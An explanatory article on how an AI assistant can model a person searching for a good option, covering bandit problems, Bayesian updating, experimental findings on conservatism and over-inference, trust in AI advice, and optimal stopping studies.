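# Slow belief revision and excessive exploration: how AI assistants model people who search, and what happens when the model is wrong

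## What does an assistant need to know about a person who is searching?

Sequential search means looking for a good option by trying options one at a time, with a limited number of tries, and seeing each result before choosing the next. A chemist who changes the temperature and duration of a reaction from run to run is doing this. So is a newcomer to a town who eats somewhere different each week and eventually settles on a favourite. An AI assistant can join the chemist's search by suggesting the next experiment, or by setting the temperature while the chemist sets the duration. Either way, it has to guess what the chemist will do next, which depends on both what the chemist wants and what the chemist believes about the options.

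Two habits complicate the guess. After each result, people may revise a belief in the right direction but by less than probability theory requires, which psychologists call conservatism. Experiments can show how often this happens. People may also explore excessively, which means trying uncertain options more often than a reward-maximising plan would with the same information and the same number of tries left. Both descriptions compare a person with a standard, so we need to define that standard first.

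### The bandit problem

The usual standard comes from the bandit problem, which takes its name from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which a searcher has a fixed list of options, called arms, and a fixed number of rounds. In each round the searcher picks one arm and receives a reward, which varies by chance around that arm's fixed average. The searcher doesn't learn what reward the other arms would have given. A news site that shows a visitor one headline faces this problem, since it sees whether the visitor clicks that headline but not whether they would have clicked a different one. An investor who buys one stock each morning does not, because the price changes of all the other stocks are public by evening.

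When people see only the payoff of the option they choose, each choice affects both what they gain and what they learn. Exploration is choosing an option to learn about it, and exploitation is choosing the one that currently looks best. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces the problem to a 1933 paper by the biostatistician William Thompson, who had in mind medical trials, where learning which drug is better can mean giving some patients the worse one. The problem went unsolved for decades. According to the statistician Peter Whittle, whom Jacko quotes, someone suggested during the Second World War that the Allies drop it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

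Regret measures how much reward a searcher lost by not always choosing the best option. It uses each option's average reward, so it does not count bad luck. For example, a person who picks an option averaging 0.6 ten times, when the best option averages 0.7, has a regret of 1.

The standard for beliefs is Bayesian updating, which uses Bayes' rule to determine how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Suppose an option either succeeds or fails, and every chance of success from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. As Jacko explains, the searcher then acts as though one success and one failure had already occurred. The expected chance of success is therefore (successes + 1) / (tries + 2), which gives 1/2 before any try, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure. Someone who sees one failure and moves only from 0.50 to 0.45 is updating conservatively. The degree of conservatism, written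 α, is the weight from 0 to 1 that a person leaves on the old belief, where 0 means Bayesian updating and 1 means ignoring the evidence.

### A known option against an untried one

Suppose a person has a known option that pays 0.6 on average and an untried option that pays either 1 or 0. The person doesn't know the chance that the untried option pays 1, and at first considers every chance equally likely. The expected payoff from trying it once is therefore 0.5, so a person with one try left should take the known option. With more tries left, the untried option has the added benefit that a success would show it is probably the better option while the person can still use it again.

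Berry and Fristedt (1979) proved in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits* that, under the best plan for such choices, a person who picks the known option stays with it from then on. The person learns nothing from picking it, so they face the same choice again with fewer tries left in which to use what they could learn from the unknown option. The known option is therefore worth 0.6 times the number of tries left, which shortens the calculation.

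The value of trying the other option comes from backward induction, which means finding the best final choice for every situation that could arise, then working back to the present. Yu (2011) gives the equations in *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions*. An option's value is its expected immediate payoff plus the expected value of making the best choices afterward, after updating beliefs based on the result. The searcher takes the option with the higher value.

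With two tries left, the first try of the untried option is worth 0.5. If it succeeds, which happens half the time, its expected chance of success rises to 2/3, and the person uses it again for 0.667. If it fails, the person returns to the known option for 0.6. The total is 0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.133, compared with 1.2 for using the known option both times.

Suppose the person has three tries left and uses the first on the other option, where the chance of success is 1/2. If it fails, the person takes the known option for the remaining two tries, worth 1.2. If it succeeds, the person stays with the other option, and the next try is worth 0.667. A second success (chance 2/3) makes the last try worth 0.75, while a failure brings the expected chance back to 1/2, so the person takes the known option, worth 0.6. The two tries after a first success are therefore worth 0.667 + ⅔ × 0.75 +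 ⅓ × 0.6 = 1.367. Starting with the other option is worth 0.5 + ½ × 1.367 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.783 in total, slightly less than the 1.8 from taking the known option three times.

With four tries left, a failure on the other option leads to three tries of the known option, worth 1.8. A success leads to three tries worth 2.067 by the same method. Trying the other option is therefore worth 0.5 + ½ × 2.067 + ½ × 1.8 = 2.433, while using the known option for all four tries is worth 2.4.

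| Tries left | Known option throughout | Untried option first, then the best plan | Known payoff at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.133 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.783 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.433 | 0.616 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.087 | 0.636 |

The answer flips because the break-even payoff in the last column drops below 0.6 when the number of tries left goes from four to three. Yu proved in a more general setting that this payoff never rises as tries run out. Exploring is right with four tries left and excessive with three, even though the person and their information are the same. So we can't tell whether someone is exploring too much unless we know how many tries they thought they had.

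The mistake also barely reduces the reward. With three tries left, the loss is 0.017, under one per cent of the reward, which no observer could detect from a person's winnings. Regret doesn't reveal the mistake either, because even the best possible plan has some. A person who knew the untried option's true chance, and so always chose the better of the two, would average 0.68 a try, or 2.72 over four. The best plan for someone who doesn't know that chance earns an average of 2.433, which is an expected regret of 0.287.

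People do at least respond to the number of tries they have left. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* reports that participants chose the high-value option less often, and a novel one more often, when they had more choices ahead of them. They were right to explore more in that case, but the result doesn't show whether they explored by the right amount.

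People can't be expected to do backward induction in their heads. Jacko notes that even for two unknown arms, the full structure of the best plan is unknown and the plan can only be computed numerically. His software handled up to 4,440 tries, but the work grows so fast with the number of arms that larger problems need approximations. Bounded rationality is the idea that a person decides as well as limited time, memory and computing power allow, usually by using a shortcut. One shortcut that recurs in this field is the upper confidence bound (UCB), which scores each option by its expected value plus β times its standard deviation (a measure of how uncertain the value is) and picks the highest score. β is the exploration weight, which sets how much a person adds to an option's value for being uncertain. Some such bonus is sensible, since Yu showed that when the alternative is known and expected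 payoffs are equal, an option is worth more the less one knows about it.

### Sharing the controls

Unlike someone facing a row of slot machines, the chemist has far too many combinations of temperature and duration to try them all. But neighbouring settings tend to give similar yields, so each result helps predict the yields of untried settings. The chemist is trying to find the maximum of an unknown function. Participants in *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* had a similar task, with 25 choices on a grid of 64 tiles where neighbouring tiles gave similar rewards.

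Researchers often model a searcher's beliefs in such a task with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For each untried point, it gives an expected value and an uncertainty. Near a past result, the expected value is close to that result and the uncertainty is small. The uncertainty is large at points far from all past results. *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* presents the Gaussian process as a candidate account of how people generalise, for instance when they have pressed a gas pedal a few times and predict how the car will respond to the next press.

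Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents*, built the case in which an assistant and a person search together. The two look for the highest point of a function of two variables, on a grid of 50 by 50 points, in 20 steps. At each step the assistant picks the first coordinate, the person sees it and picks the second, and both see the value at the point they have jointly chosen. They cannot talk. The closest parlour game is Hand and Brain chess, where one partner names a piece and the other moves it: a brilliant choice of piece is a disaster if the partner does not see the move. (The "person" in these experiments was a simulated one, which made it possible to set the two habits exactly.)

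Suppose the assistant sets the temperature, the chemist chooses the duration, and one run remains. The assistant has good reason to think that a short run at the high temperature would yield 100, but the chemist expects a long run to work there and has just obtained 30 from one. At the low temperature, the chemist will pick a duration that yields 70. The high temperature is better if the chemist has learned from the 30 and will switch to a short run. If the chemist has barely revised the old belief, they will repeat the long run and get 30 again. The high temperature has the higher expected yield only if the chance of a switch exceeds 4/7. Knowing what the chemist wants doesn't help the assistant choose, because both want a high yield.

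The assistant needs a user model, which describes how the person forms beliefs and makes choices so that the assistant can predict the next choice. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues use a model with three parts: the person's current beliefs about the function (a Gaussian process), the degree of conservatism α and the exploration weight β. The assistant cannot observe any of these directly. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues point out that a user model need not describe the person accurately, and that choosing one limits the behaviours the assistant can consider. The model is mis-specified if the person's true behaviour falls outside that range or if the assistant has fixed a wrong value in the model.

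### Reading a choice

An assistant's evidence about a person is mostly their choices, which are ambiguous. Reward inference, which means working out what people want from what they choose, has usually assumed that people pick what is best for them, apart from random slips. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) explain why this assumption fails for someone who is still learning. In their example, a robot helps a person organise a desk. The person tries out arrangements to see what works, so a robot that assumes every arrangement is a favourite will learn the wrong preferences.

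Uncertainty about a person's beliefs also makes it hard to infer what they want from what they do. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider a walker who takes a long route to a vegetarian café. The walker may be avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the direct route, or may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. If the walker thought the noodle shop was open, the route is evidence of a strong liking for noodles; otherwise, it is no evidence about noodles. An assistant therefore has to infer a person's beliefs and preferences together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) faces the same problem with language models as the subjects, where a low contribution may come from little concern for others, short-sighted planning or discounting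 the future.

In the known-against-untried example, suppose an assistant watches a person with three tries left pick the untried option, which is a slight mistake according to the table. Perhaps the person enjoys that option, and a pleasure worth 0.02 per use is enough to make it the better choice. Perhaps the person had one success with it long ago, before it changed. Under that outdated belief the choice is clearly correct, because the option is worth 2.067 and the known one 1.8. Or perhaps the person wants to learn, and gives learning more weight than three tries justify. In the first case the assistant should leave the person alone, in the second it should tell them that the option has changed, and in the third it should remind them how few tries remain.

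The two habits can also produce the same choices. Suppose a person has five tries, enough to make the untried option the right first choice, and it fails. By Bayes' rule its expected chance of success is now 1/3, and with four tries left another attempt is worth 2.133, against 2.4 for the known option. If the person tries it again anyway, they may have revised the belief correctly but explore far too much. Equally, they may have disregarded the failure altogether (α = 1) and planned faultlessly from a belief that still puts the chance at 1/2, which makes another attempt worth 2.433. A second failure may distinguish the two. With three tries left, the unchanged belief of the person who disregards failures makes the known option better by 0.017, so they go back to it, while the over-explorer may well keep trying the other.

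## Do people revise their beliefs too little?

Someone who ignores a failure altogether (α = 1) is an extreme case. Psychologists have measured milder cases since the early 1960s, mostly with bags of poker chips, and they usually find that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. The one large exception, which researchers studied closely only in the 2020s, is that people tend to revise too far when the evidence is nearly worthless.

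### Chips from a bag

*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), a survey of the field, repeats an example by Ward Edwards, the psychologist who began this research. Two urns hold millions of poker chips. In one, 70% are red and the rest are blue; in the other, 70% are blue and the rest are red. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips from it, eight red and four blue. What is the chance that the chips came from the mostly red urn?

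Most people say about 70% or 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red urn as from the other, and a blue chip is 3/7 times as likely, so each blue chip cancels a red one. That leaves four red chips and odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. An answer of 70% would be correct after a single red chip.

The example was hypothetical, but Edwards and his student Larry Phillips published experiments of this kind in 1966, and dozens more followed. Typically the experimenter tells participants what each bag contains, picks a bag, and draws chips from it one at a time. After each draw, the participants say how likely each bag now seems. Phillips and Edwards found that people revised their estimates too little, and that they fell further short when the bags were more lopsided, so that each chip carried more information. In one experiment they showed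 participants four sequences of twenty chips and told them after each sequence which bag the chips had come from. By the last sequence the answers were closer to Bayes' rule, though still not extreme enough.

Edwards had started with something much harder. Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, which reports three years of work for the US Air Force, describes a task with four hypotheses, twelve possible observations and a display of 48 probabilities. No participant came near the certainty that the data justified. It would be natural to blame the complexity, which is why Edwards moved on to bags of chips, and there the shortfall was smaller but still present. The Air Force had a practical interest in this. Its command systems gathered information by sophisticated means and then, as Edwards complained, processed it just as Alexander the Great had, by showing it to the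 commander and letting him decide. (Edwards's own proposal was to have a machine do the combining.)

Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, gave the rule of thumb that it takes between two and five observations to change a person's beliefs as much as one observation should.

### How far short people fall

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. To measure the shortfall, Benjamin puts an exponent on this ratio. An exponent of 1 gives Bayes' rule and an exponent of 0 means ignoring the evidence, so the scale of this evidence weight is the reverse of α's. The table gives Benjamin's pooled estimates. Its last two columns apply them to Edwards's urns, using the twelve-chip sample in the top two rows and a single red chip in the others.

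| What participants saw | Evidence weight | Bayesian answer | Answer with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample at once | 0.20 | 97% | 66% |
| Whole sample at once, with pay for accuracy | 0.38 | 97% | 78% |
| A single chip | 0.70 | 70% | 64% |
| A single chip, with pay for accuracy | 0.86 | 70% | 67% |
| One chip after another, with an answer after each | 0.53 | 70% | 61% |

People look far worse in the top row than in the rows below it, mostly because of sample size. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed this effect with decks of cards marked with two letters, one of which appeared on two-thirds of the cards. People saw a sample and estimated the probability that its more common letter was also the more common one in the deck. For a sample of 4 cards against 2, the median answer was 68%, and the correct answer was 80%. For 8 against 4, the median was 70%, and the correct answer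 was 94%. For 40 against 20, the median was again 70%, but the correct answer was almost 100%. People seem to go largely by the proportion of each letter, whereas Bayes' rule here depends only on the difference between the two counts.

A chemist who sees one yield at a time is closer to the lower rows. People in such tasks don't keep a tally of the results and recompute their belief from it each time. In one experiment, participants who saw ten signals one by one ended with a different belief from those who saw the same ten in pairs or in fives. Several experiments found that the earliest signals in a sequence counted for more than those in the middle, and several others found that the latest did. So an assistant that knows which results a person has seen, but not their order, lacks information relevant to what that person believes.

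The 0.53 is an average over experiments with estimates from 0.25 to 1.23, and over very different people. Researchers who looked at individuals found that between a third and a half of participants did not change their answer at all after receiving a signal. A weight of about a half could therefore describe someone who always revises part of the way, or someone who revises fully half the time and otherwise does not revise. An assistant would be working with quite different people in these two cases. One researcher attributed the whole shortfall to the participants who did not revise, but others removed them from the data and found that the rest still revised too little.

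People also give too little weight to what they believed beforehand, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. Kahneman and Tversky gave two groups the same description of a man called Jack, who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and asked how likely he was to be an engineer. One group believed the description came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other believed the pool had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the two groups' odds should have differed by a factor of 5.4. Their average answers across this and four similar descriptions were 55% and 50%, so their odds differed by a factor of only 1.2.

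People can underweight both the new evidence and the old belief, because the two weights needn't add up to one. When both are too low, they pull the answer towards 50%. In the one-at-a-time experiments, the average weight on the old belief was 0.88. Suppose a person with these average weights is 90% sure of the mostly red bag, and then draws a red chip from bags mixed 60 to 40. Bayes' rule raises the belief to 93%. The person's belief instead falls to 89.6%, because they lose more by underweighting the old belief than they gain from the chip. No value of α between 0 and 1 can reproduce this fall, since α only sets how much of the correct upward step a person takes.

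### When the evidence is weak

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that all this work had left out very weak signals. Benjamin had listed over 500 experimental conditions in which people learned from symmetrical signals of this kind, and none used a signal weaker than a chip from a 60/40 bag. Much of the evidence people see outside the laboratory is weaker than that. They learn very little about the eventual outcome from one more opinion poll or one day's movement in share prices.

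The experiment took place online with 500 people. A computer picked a green or a purple deck, each equally likely. If the green deck had, say, 55% diamonds and 45% spades, the purple one had the reverse. Participants saw one card and said how likely each deck was, and more accurate answers improved their chance of a large bonus. The experiment used sixteen signal strengths. The weakest should move a person's estimate from 50% to 50.5%, and the strongest should move it to 95%.

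People moved too little after strong signals, as usual, but too far after weak ones, which is called over-inference. The switch came at a signal that should take a person's belief to 64%. The table shows a few points on the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the answers.

| Correct answer | Answer on the fitted curve | Weight on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
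| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 68.5% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.7 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.7 |

The errors at the top of the table are tiny in percentage points, but they matter because weak evidence tends to arrive in a steady stream, and a person who doubles the weight of each item will keep changing their mind for no good reason. The 64% figure also varied with the size of the deck. It was 61% with 337 cards and 68% with 1,665, although the proportions were the same.

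The pattern had partly appeared before, in one of the studies for the Air Force. When Edwards degraded the data until they were almost worthless, participants' estimates became too extreme. But Edwards concluded that conservatism was very nearly universal, and later studies mostly used strong signals.

Augenblick and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in markets, where people had real money at stake. Nobody can say exactly how informative a piece of market news is, so they used a test that doesn't require knowing this. If beliefs are Bayesian, their total movement (the sum of squared changes) should on average equal the fall in uncertainty. Prices in a sports-betting market, covering more than 20,000 events, moved too much early on, when each piece of news said little about the result, and too little near the end. Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index also moved too much until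 about two weeks before the options expired. Prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, so they are less direct evidence about beliefs than the card experiment, but they make it less likely that the result is limited to people guessing about decks of cards for small sums.

This matters for a user model because no value of α can represent a person who over-infers. If the chemist reads too much into a slightly better yield and too little into a far better one, the best single value of α will depend on how informative the results are, and an assistant that learns α from decisive experiments will misjudge how the chemist responds to noisy ones.

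### Why people fall short

Edwards thought that the major cause of conservatism was probably a failure to combine data: people know what each chip means but can't put several of them together. This fits the finding that the shortfall grows with the size of the sample. It also fits experiments in which participants estimated how likely each observation was under each hypothesis, then revised their beliefs less than those estimates implied. But people also tend to revise too little after a single chip, when there is nothing to combine. If 70% of the chips in one bag are red and 30% in the other, and both bags are equally likely, then the probability that a red chip came from the first bag is 70%, and people tend to give a lower figure.

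Cameron Peterson, Wesley DuCharme and Edwards raised a different doubt in a small study. They asked 24 students how often each possible sample would turn up from each bag. The students' estimates were too even, giving unlikely samples too much of a chance. When the researchers applied Bayes' rule to these mistaken estimates, the results closely matched the students' beliefs about the bags. So the students may have combined the evidence correctly but started from wrong ideas about what random samples look like. This can't explain the single-chip result either, since nobody is likely to think that a bag with 70% red chips yields a red one less than 70% of the time.

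A dislike of giving extreme answers may explain some of this conservatism, but not all of it. Edwards tested part of this idea by having some participants answer in odds, which have no upper limit, instead of probabilities. They were less conservative than the others, but still clearly conservative. DuCharme later found that people's answers nearly matched Bayes' rule when the correct answer lay between about 27% and 73%, and were not extreme enough outside that range. If a dislike of extreme answers were the only cause, problems with the same correct answer would always get the same reply. But Benjamin points to an experiment by Dale Griffin and Tversky with samples of 3 out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 and 10 out of 17. One outcome leads by three in each sample, so the correct answer is always 77%, yet people gave less extreme answers for the larger samples.

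*Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism* (Corner, Harris and Hahn, 2010) suggested that participants might not trust the experimenter. They had some reason for distrust, because in many of the classic experiments the draws weren't random. The experimenter felt for a mark on the chips and pulled out the colour that the plan called for. Under Bayes' rule, a participant who suspects that the draw of a red chip may not be random should learn less from it.

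Corner and colleagues simulated a participant who thinks the experimenter reports the true colour of each random draw only 60% of the time. The simulated participant was conservative, and more so with 70/30 bags than with 60/40 ones, as Phillips and Edwards had found with real people. The difference is very small, though. Their formula gives a red chip 19.7% of its proper weight with the 60/40 bags and 18.9% with the 70/30 bags. And 60% is a drastic level of distrust, since 50% would make the chips worthless as evidence. The simulation shows that distrust could produce conservatism. To test whether it does, they proposed letting participants draw the chips themselves and seeing if the effect disappears.

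David Navon (1978) made a broader case for caution in *The importance of being conservative*. He proved that someone who treats related pieces of evidence as independent, or doubtful data as reliable, is likely to end up too certain. Suppose the chemist gets two good yields in one afternoon, using a thermometer that reads too low. The two results share an error, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent results. In ordinary life people often can't tell how related or how reliable their evidence is, and Navon argued that a habit of revising beliefs too little makes up for this. The chips in an urn experiment are supposed to be independent, so the habit would be an understandable mistake there.

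Neither distrust nor caution can explain why people over-infer from weak signals. Doubting a source can only weaken its evidence. Someone who distrusts a computer's card draws should have revised their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires at all sixteen signal strengths.

Augenblick and colleagues offer an explanation for both errors. They suppose that people have only a rough sense of how strong a signal is, so they rely partly on how strong they expect signals to be. As a result, people overestimate signals that are much weaker than usual and underestimate those that are much stronger. In this model, the switching point depends on what people have come to expect, so somebody used to decisive laboratory results would start under-reacting at a higher signal strength than somebody used to share prices.

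The explanation implies that people with a less precise sense of signal strength should make both errors more, and several comparisons support this. People who got all three questions right on a short test of careful reasoning gave weak signals less weight than people who got none right (by 0.52) and gave strong signals slightly more (by 0.15). Both errors also shrank over the twelve rounds. Participants with the most erratic answers made the largest errors, although erratic answers would produce some of that pattern automatically. A general dislike of extreme answers would not push anyone's estimate from 51% to 52%. A reluctance to say "50%" does not explain that shift either, since 69 of the 72 people who saw a card from evenly mixed decks answered exactly 50%.

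This is the best account so far of how people respond to one signal, but it leaves out the effect of sample size. Participants gave three cards shown at once less weight than a single card with the same correct answer. So Edwards may have been right that combining evidence is a separate difficulty, though participants always saw the three cards later in the session, when they may have been more cautious for other reasons.

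### Who is conservative

The averages seem to combine some people who are very conservative with others who are the reverse, rather than reflecting a population in which nearly everyone is a little conservative. In *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) asked people to draw their beliefs as bar charts, with one bar for each possible share of red chips in a bag, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. People drew the chart again after seeing four red chips and one blue. The researchers could then estimate how much weight each person gave to the chips and how much to their starting belief.

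Across three experiments, the share of people who gave the chips too little weight ranged from 39% to 71%, depending on the condition. Most of the rest gave them too much. Many people also ignored their starting beliefs, but less often when the experimenters supplied the belief. When people had to form their own, about half practically disregarded it.

Howe and colleagues found no reliable link between the weight people give to their earlier beliefs and the weight they give to new results. The correlations ran from −0.04 to 0.18, and none was statistically significant. An assistant that has worked out how a person treats new results has therefore learned next to nothing about how they treat what they knew before, and would have to find that out separately.

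They drew the whole chart because a single number doesn't show how firmly a person holds a belief. Two people might both think that a third of the chips are red, but one is fairly confident that the bag is mixed, while the other thinks it is probably nearly all one colour but doesn't know which. If both follow Bayes' rule exactly, one red chip raises the first person's estimate to 43% and the second's to 71%. Someone who knew only their earlier estimates might well call the first person conservative, even though both updated correctly. An assistant can make the same mistake when it sees a person barely react to a bad result from an option that has given them good results for years.

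Training can teach people to give more extreme answers without teaching them how to weigh evidence. Benjamin describes an experiment that had this result. Participants learned the correct answer after each of 60 problems, and their conservatism disappeared within about ten. But when they moved on to a new kind of problem, one that untrained people tend to get right, their answers were too extreme.

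### Advice from an AI

An assistant's suggestion is itself evidence, and the person has to decide how much weight to give it. Two experiments from 2026 looked at how people do this.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on three tasks in varying order. The AI was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to let the AI answer, saw whether it was right, and estimated how likely it was to be right next time.

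Before each task, participants also said what they would think if the AI's next answer turned out right or wrong. From these replies, the researchers worked out how firm each person's starting belief was, and so how far each result ought to move it. Their beliefs actually moved about half that far. This is stronger evidence of conservatism than a comparison with a belief set by the experimenter, because the standard came from the participants' own forecasts of how they would react.

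Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. If a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, it was three or four points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict. It was the same AI, the participants didn't know that its accuracy varied by design, and someone who has watched a system get seven grammar questions out of ten wrong has some reason to question its travel plans. Either way, what people think of an assistant's suggestions about temperature may depend on how it did earlier on a different task.

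Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found a pattern that doesn't look like conservatism. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information a person receives.) They showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. Participants then saw an AI's prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time, while the participants were right 62% of the time before the advice and 66% after it, so they would have done better to follow it much more often.

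People who were nearly sure hardly changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them. Those who were unsure moved by about eight points when the AI disagreed. People who were nearly sure moved the most when the AI disagreed. For example, those who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 32% when the AI said "over".

Half of the participants knew how often the AI got each age group right, so a rough comparison with Bayes' rule is possible. The AI said "over" for 83% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who weren't, so that answer should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by about 2.8. A belief of 2.5% should then rise to just under 7%, but participants' beliefs rose to 32%. A belief of 45% should rise by 24 points, to 69%, but theirs rose by eight. By this standard, people gave the advice far too much weight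 when they were certain and far too little when they were unsure.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this result. The other half of the participants knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, and Kovach and colleagues stress that there is no single correct answer for them. Oddly, both halves revised their beliefs in much the same way, so the accuracy figures had little effect on how people used the advice. It's also doubtful that someone who moves a slider to 2.5% after four seconds is that sure. If such answers were partly careless, moving away from them was sensible.

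Even so, an assistant shouldn't assume that a person is equally conservative in responding to their own results and to its advice. Kovach and colleagues tested a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights like those Benjamin uses. It predicted people's answers less well than rules in which people leave a belief unchanged if it already agrees with the advice. An earlier study found that a similar rule did comparatively well for radiologists, who gave too little weight to AI advice about X-rays. Experts who read images for a living may be less willing to change their minds than people guessing strangers' ages.

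### From urns to search

It is unclear how much of this carries over to a person who is searching. In an urn experiment, the researcher states the two possibilities and the odds, supplies the evidence, and asks for a number. A searcher has to work out what is possible, is rewarded for good results rather than accurate beliefs, and chooses what to look at next. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues comes closest to this. In every round, people chose between their own answer and the AI's, then revised their belief about the AI, and they could earn a bonus for doing well. But they saw whether the AI was right even when they had answered for themselves, so their choices did not affect what they could learn.

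Two of the other experiments gave people some control over how much evidence they saw. In one condition, Howe and colleagues let people draw as many extra chips as they liked before stating a belief. Choosing when to stop evidently didn't make people less conservative, since 58% of them were conservative, compared with 50% after the first five chips. Augenblick and colleagues let people buy up to three cards before guessing the deck. Most bought at least one card when the cards were too weak to be worth the price, and 81% bought fewer than three when the cards were strong enough that buying all three was best. So people who misjudge evidence may also misjudge which evidence is worth getting, although curiosity could explain some of the purchases of weak cards.

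The evidence also differs in form, since a chip is red or blue and a yield is a number on a scale. Benjamin found only a few experiments with numerical evidence. In those, people updated less than Bayes' rule prescribes when the number was far from what either hypothesis predicted, and otherwise updated about as much as it prescribes or more. If distrust of the experimenter partly explains conservatism, chemists who run their own reactions should show less conservatism.

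The largest difference is that in an urn experiment people keep seeing more chips whatever they believe, while in a search their beliefs determine which evidence they see. Suppose a chemist is too optimistic about long runs and revises that belief slowly. The chemist will waste some tries on long runs, but each disappointing yield adds to the evidence against them, and the chemist eventually becomes less optimistic. Now suppose the chemist is too pessimistic about short runs and so never tries one. The chemist then gets no results that could correct the belief, however well or badly they would have learned from them. The chemist can correct it only by being willing to occasionally try options that look worse than the best one.

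## Do people explore too much when they search?

Whether people explore too much depends on the task. When they pay for every look, or can't go back to an option they have passed up, they usually stop too soon. When they can return to a good option as often as they like, they tend to keep trying new ones for too long. Exploration is harder to judge in the chemist's problem, finding the highest point of an unknown function, because the best plan is too hard to compute, so researchers have compared people with computer algorithms or with a looser standard for a sensible choice.

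### Knowing when to stop

In some searches the only decision is when to stop. In *Cognitive Models of Optimal Sequential Search with Recall*, Bhatia, He and colleagues (2021) showed people 35 closed boxes in each round. Every box held between 100 and 999 gems, with each number equally likely. Opening a box cost 1 to 50 gems, depending on the round, and people ended the round by taking the contents of any box they liked.

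The best plan is to open boxes until one holds more than a threshold, which depends only on the cost of opening a box. When a box costs 50 gems, the threshold is 700. The next box has a one in three chance of holding more than 700, and if it does, it exceeds 700 by about 150 on average. Opening it therefore gains an average of ⅓ × 150 = 50 gems, the same as its cost. When a box costs one gem, the threshold is 958.

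Someone following this plan would open 10.3 boxes a round on average. Participants opened 3.9 when the boxes showed a number and 3.4 when they showed a picture of the gems. They stopped below the threshold in 53% and 60% of rounds, and searched past it in only 3% and 2%. They opened more boxes when each box cost less to open, but too few at every price.

As a result, they won about a tenth less than they could have. But only one of the 80 rounds counted for payment, at one cent per gem, so stopping early cost the average participant only about a cent a round. To earn that cent, they would have had to open six or seven more boxes. Bhatia and colleagues found that people's choices fit a sensible threshold rule once the rule allowed for the effort of opening boxes, a dislike of risk and occasional mistakes.

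Careless mistakes alone can make a person look impatient. Suppose someone means to hold out for 900 gems but does the opposite of what they intended one time in four. Most boxes hold less than 900, so most of their mistakes are stops. After each box, they have a 22% chance of stopping by mistake and only an 8% chance of stopping as intended. They open about three boxes instead of nine, and nearly three-quarters of their searches end at a box they meant to reject, so an observer would think they were far too easily satisfied.

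People also stop too soon, on average, when looking is free but they can't go back to an option they rejected. Baumann, Singmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior*, had 129 people shop for plane tickets. Participants first learned that ticket prices averaged $180, with a standard deviation of $20. In each of 200 rounds, they saw up to ten prices, one at a time, and couldn't return to one they had turned down. Anyone who reached the tenth ticket had to take it.

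A shopper who wants to pay as little as possible should accept any price below what they can expect to pay if they keep searching. This threshold is $180 for the ninth ticket, because the tenth will cost $180 on average. For the eighth ticket, the shopper has to consider both remaining tickets. Half the time the ninth will cost less than $180, and they will take it at an average price of $164. Otherwise they will take the tenth at an average of $180, so the threshold for the eighth is $172. Working backward in the same way gives about $162 for the fifth ticket and $156 for the first. The threshold therefore rises by little more than a dollar a step at first, and by $8 at the last step.

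As tickets ran out, participants raised the highest price they would accept by about the same amount each time. They accepted a ticket at position 4.7 on average, while the best plan would have stopped at 5.2. These averages are close because participants made two opposite errors. They accepted prices that were too high early in a round, then rejected good prices from about the seventh ticket on. At the ninth ticket they accepted 28% of the time, although half of all tickets were good enough by then. Together, the errors cost them 6% of what they could have earned.

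In a second experiment, Baumann and colleagues found that people searched too long when cheap tickets were rare and too little when they were common. Their third experiment used everyday products with prices based on Amazon's, and people again stopped slightly too soon.

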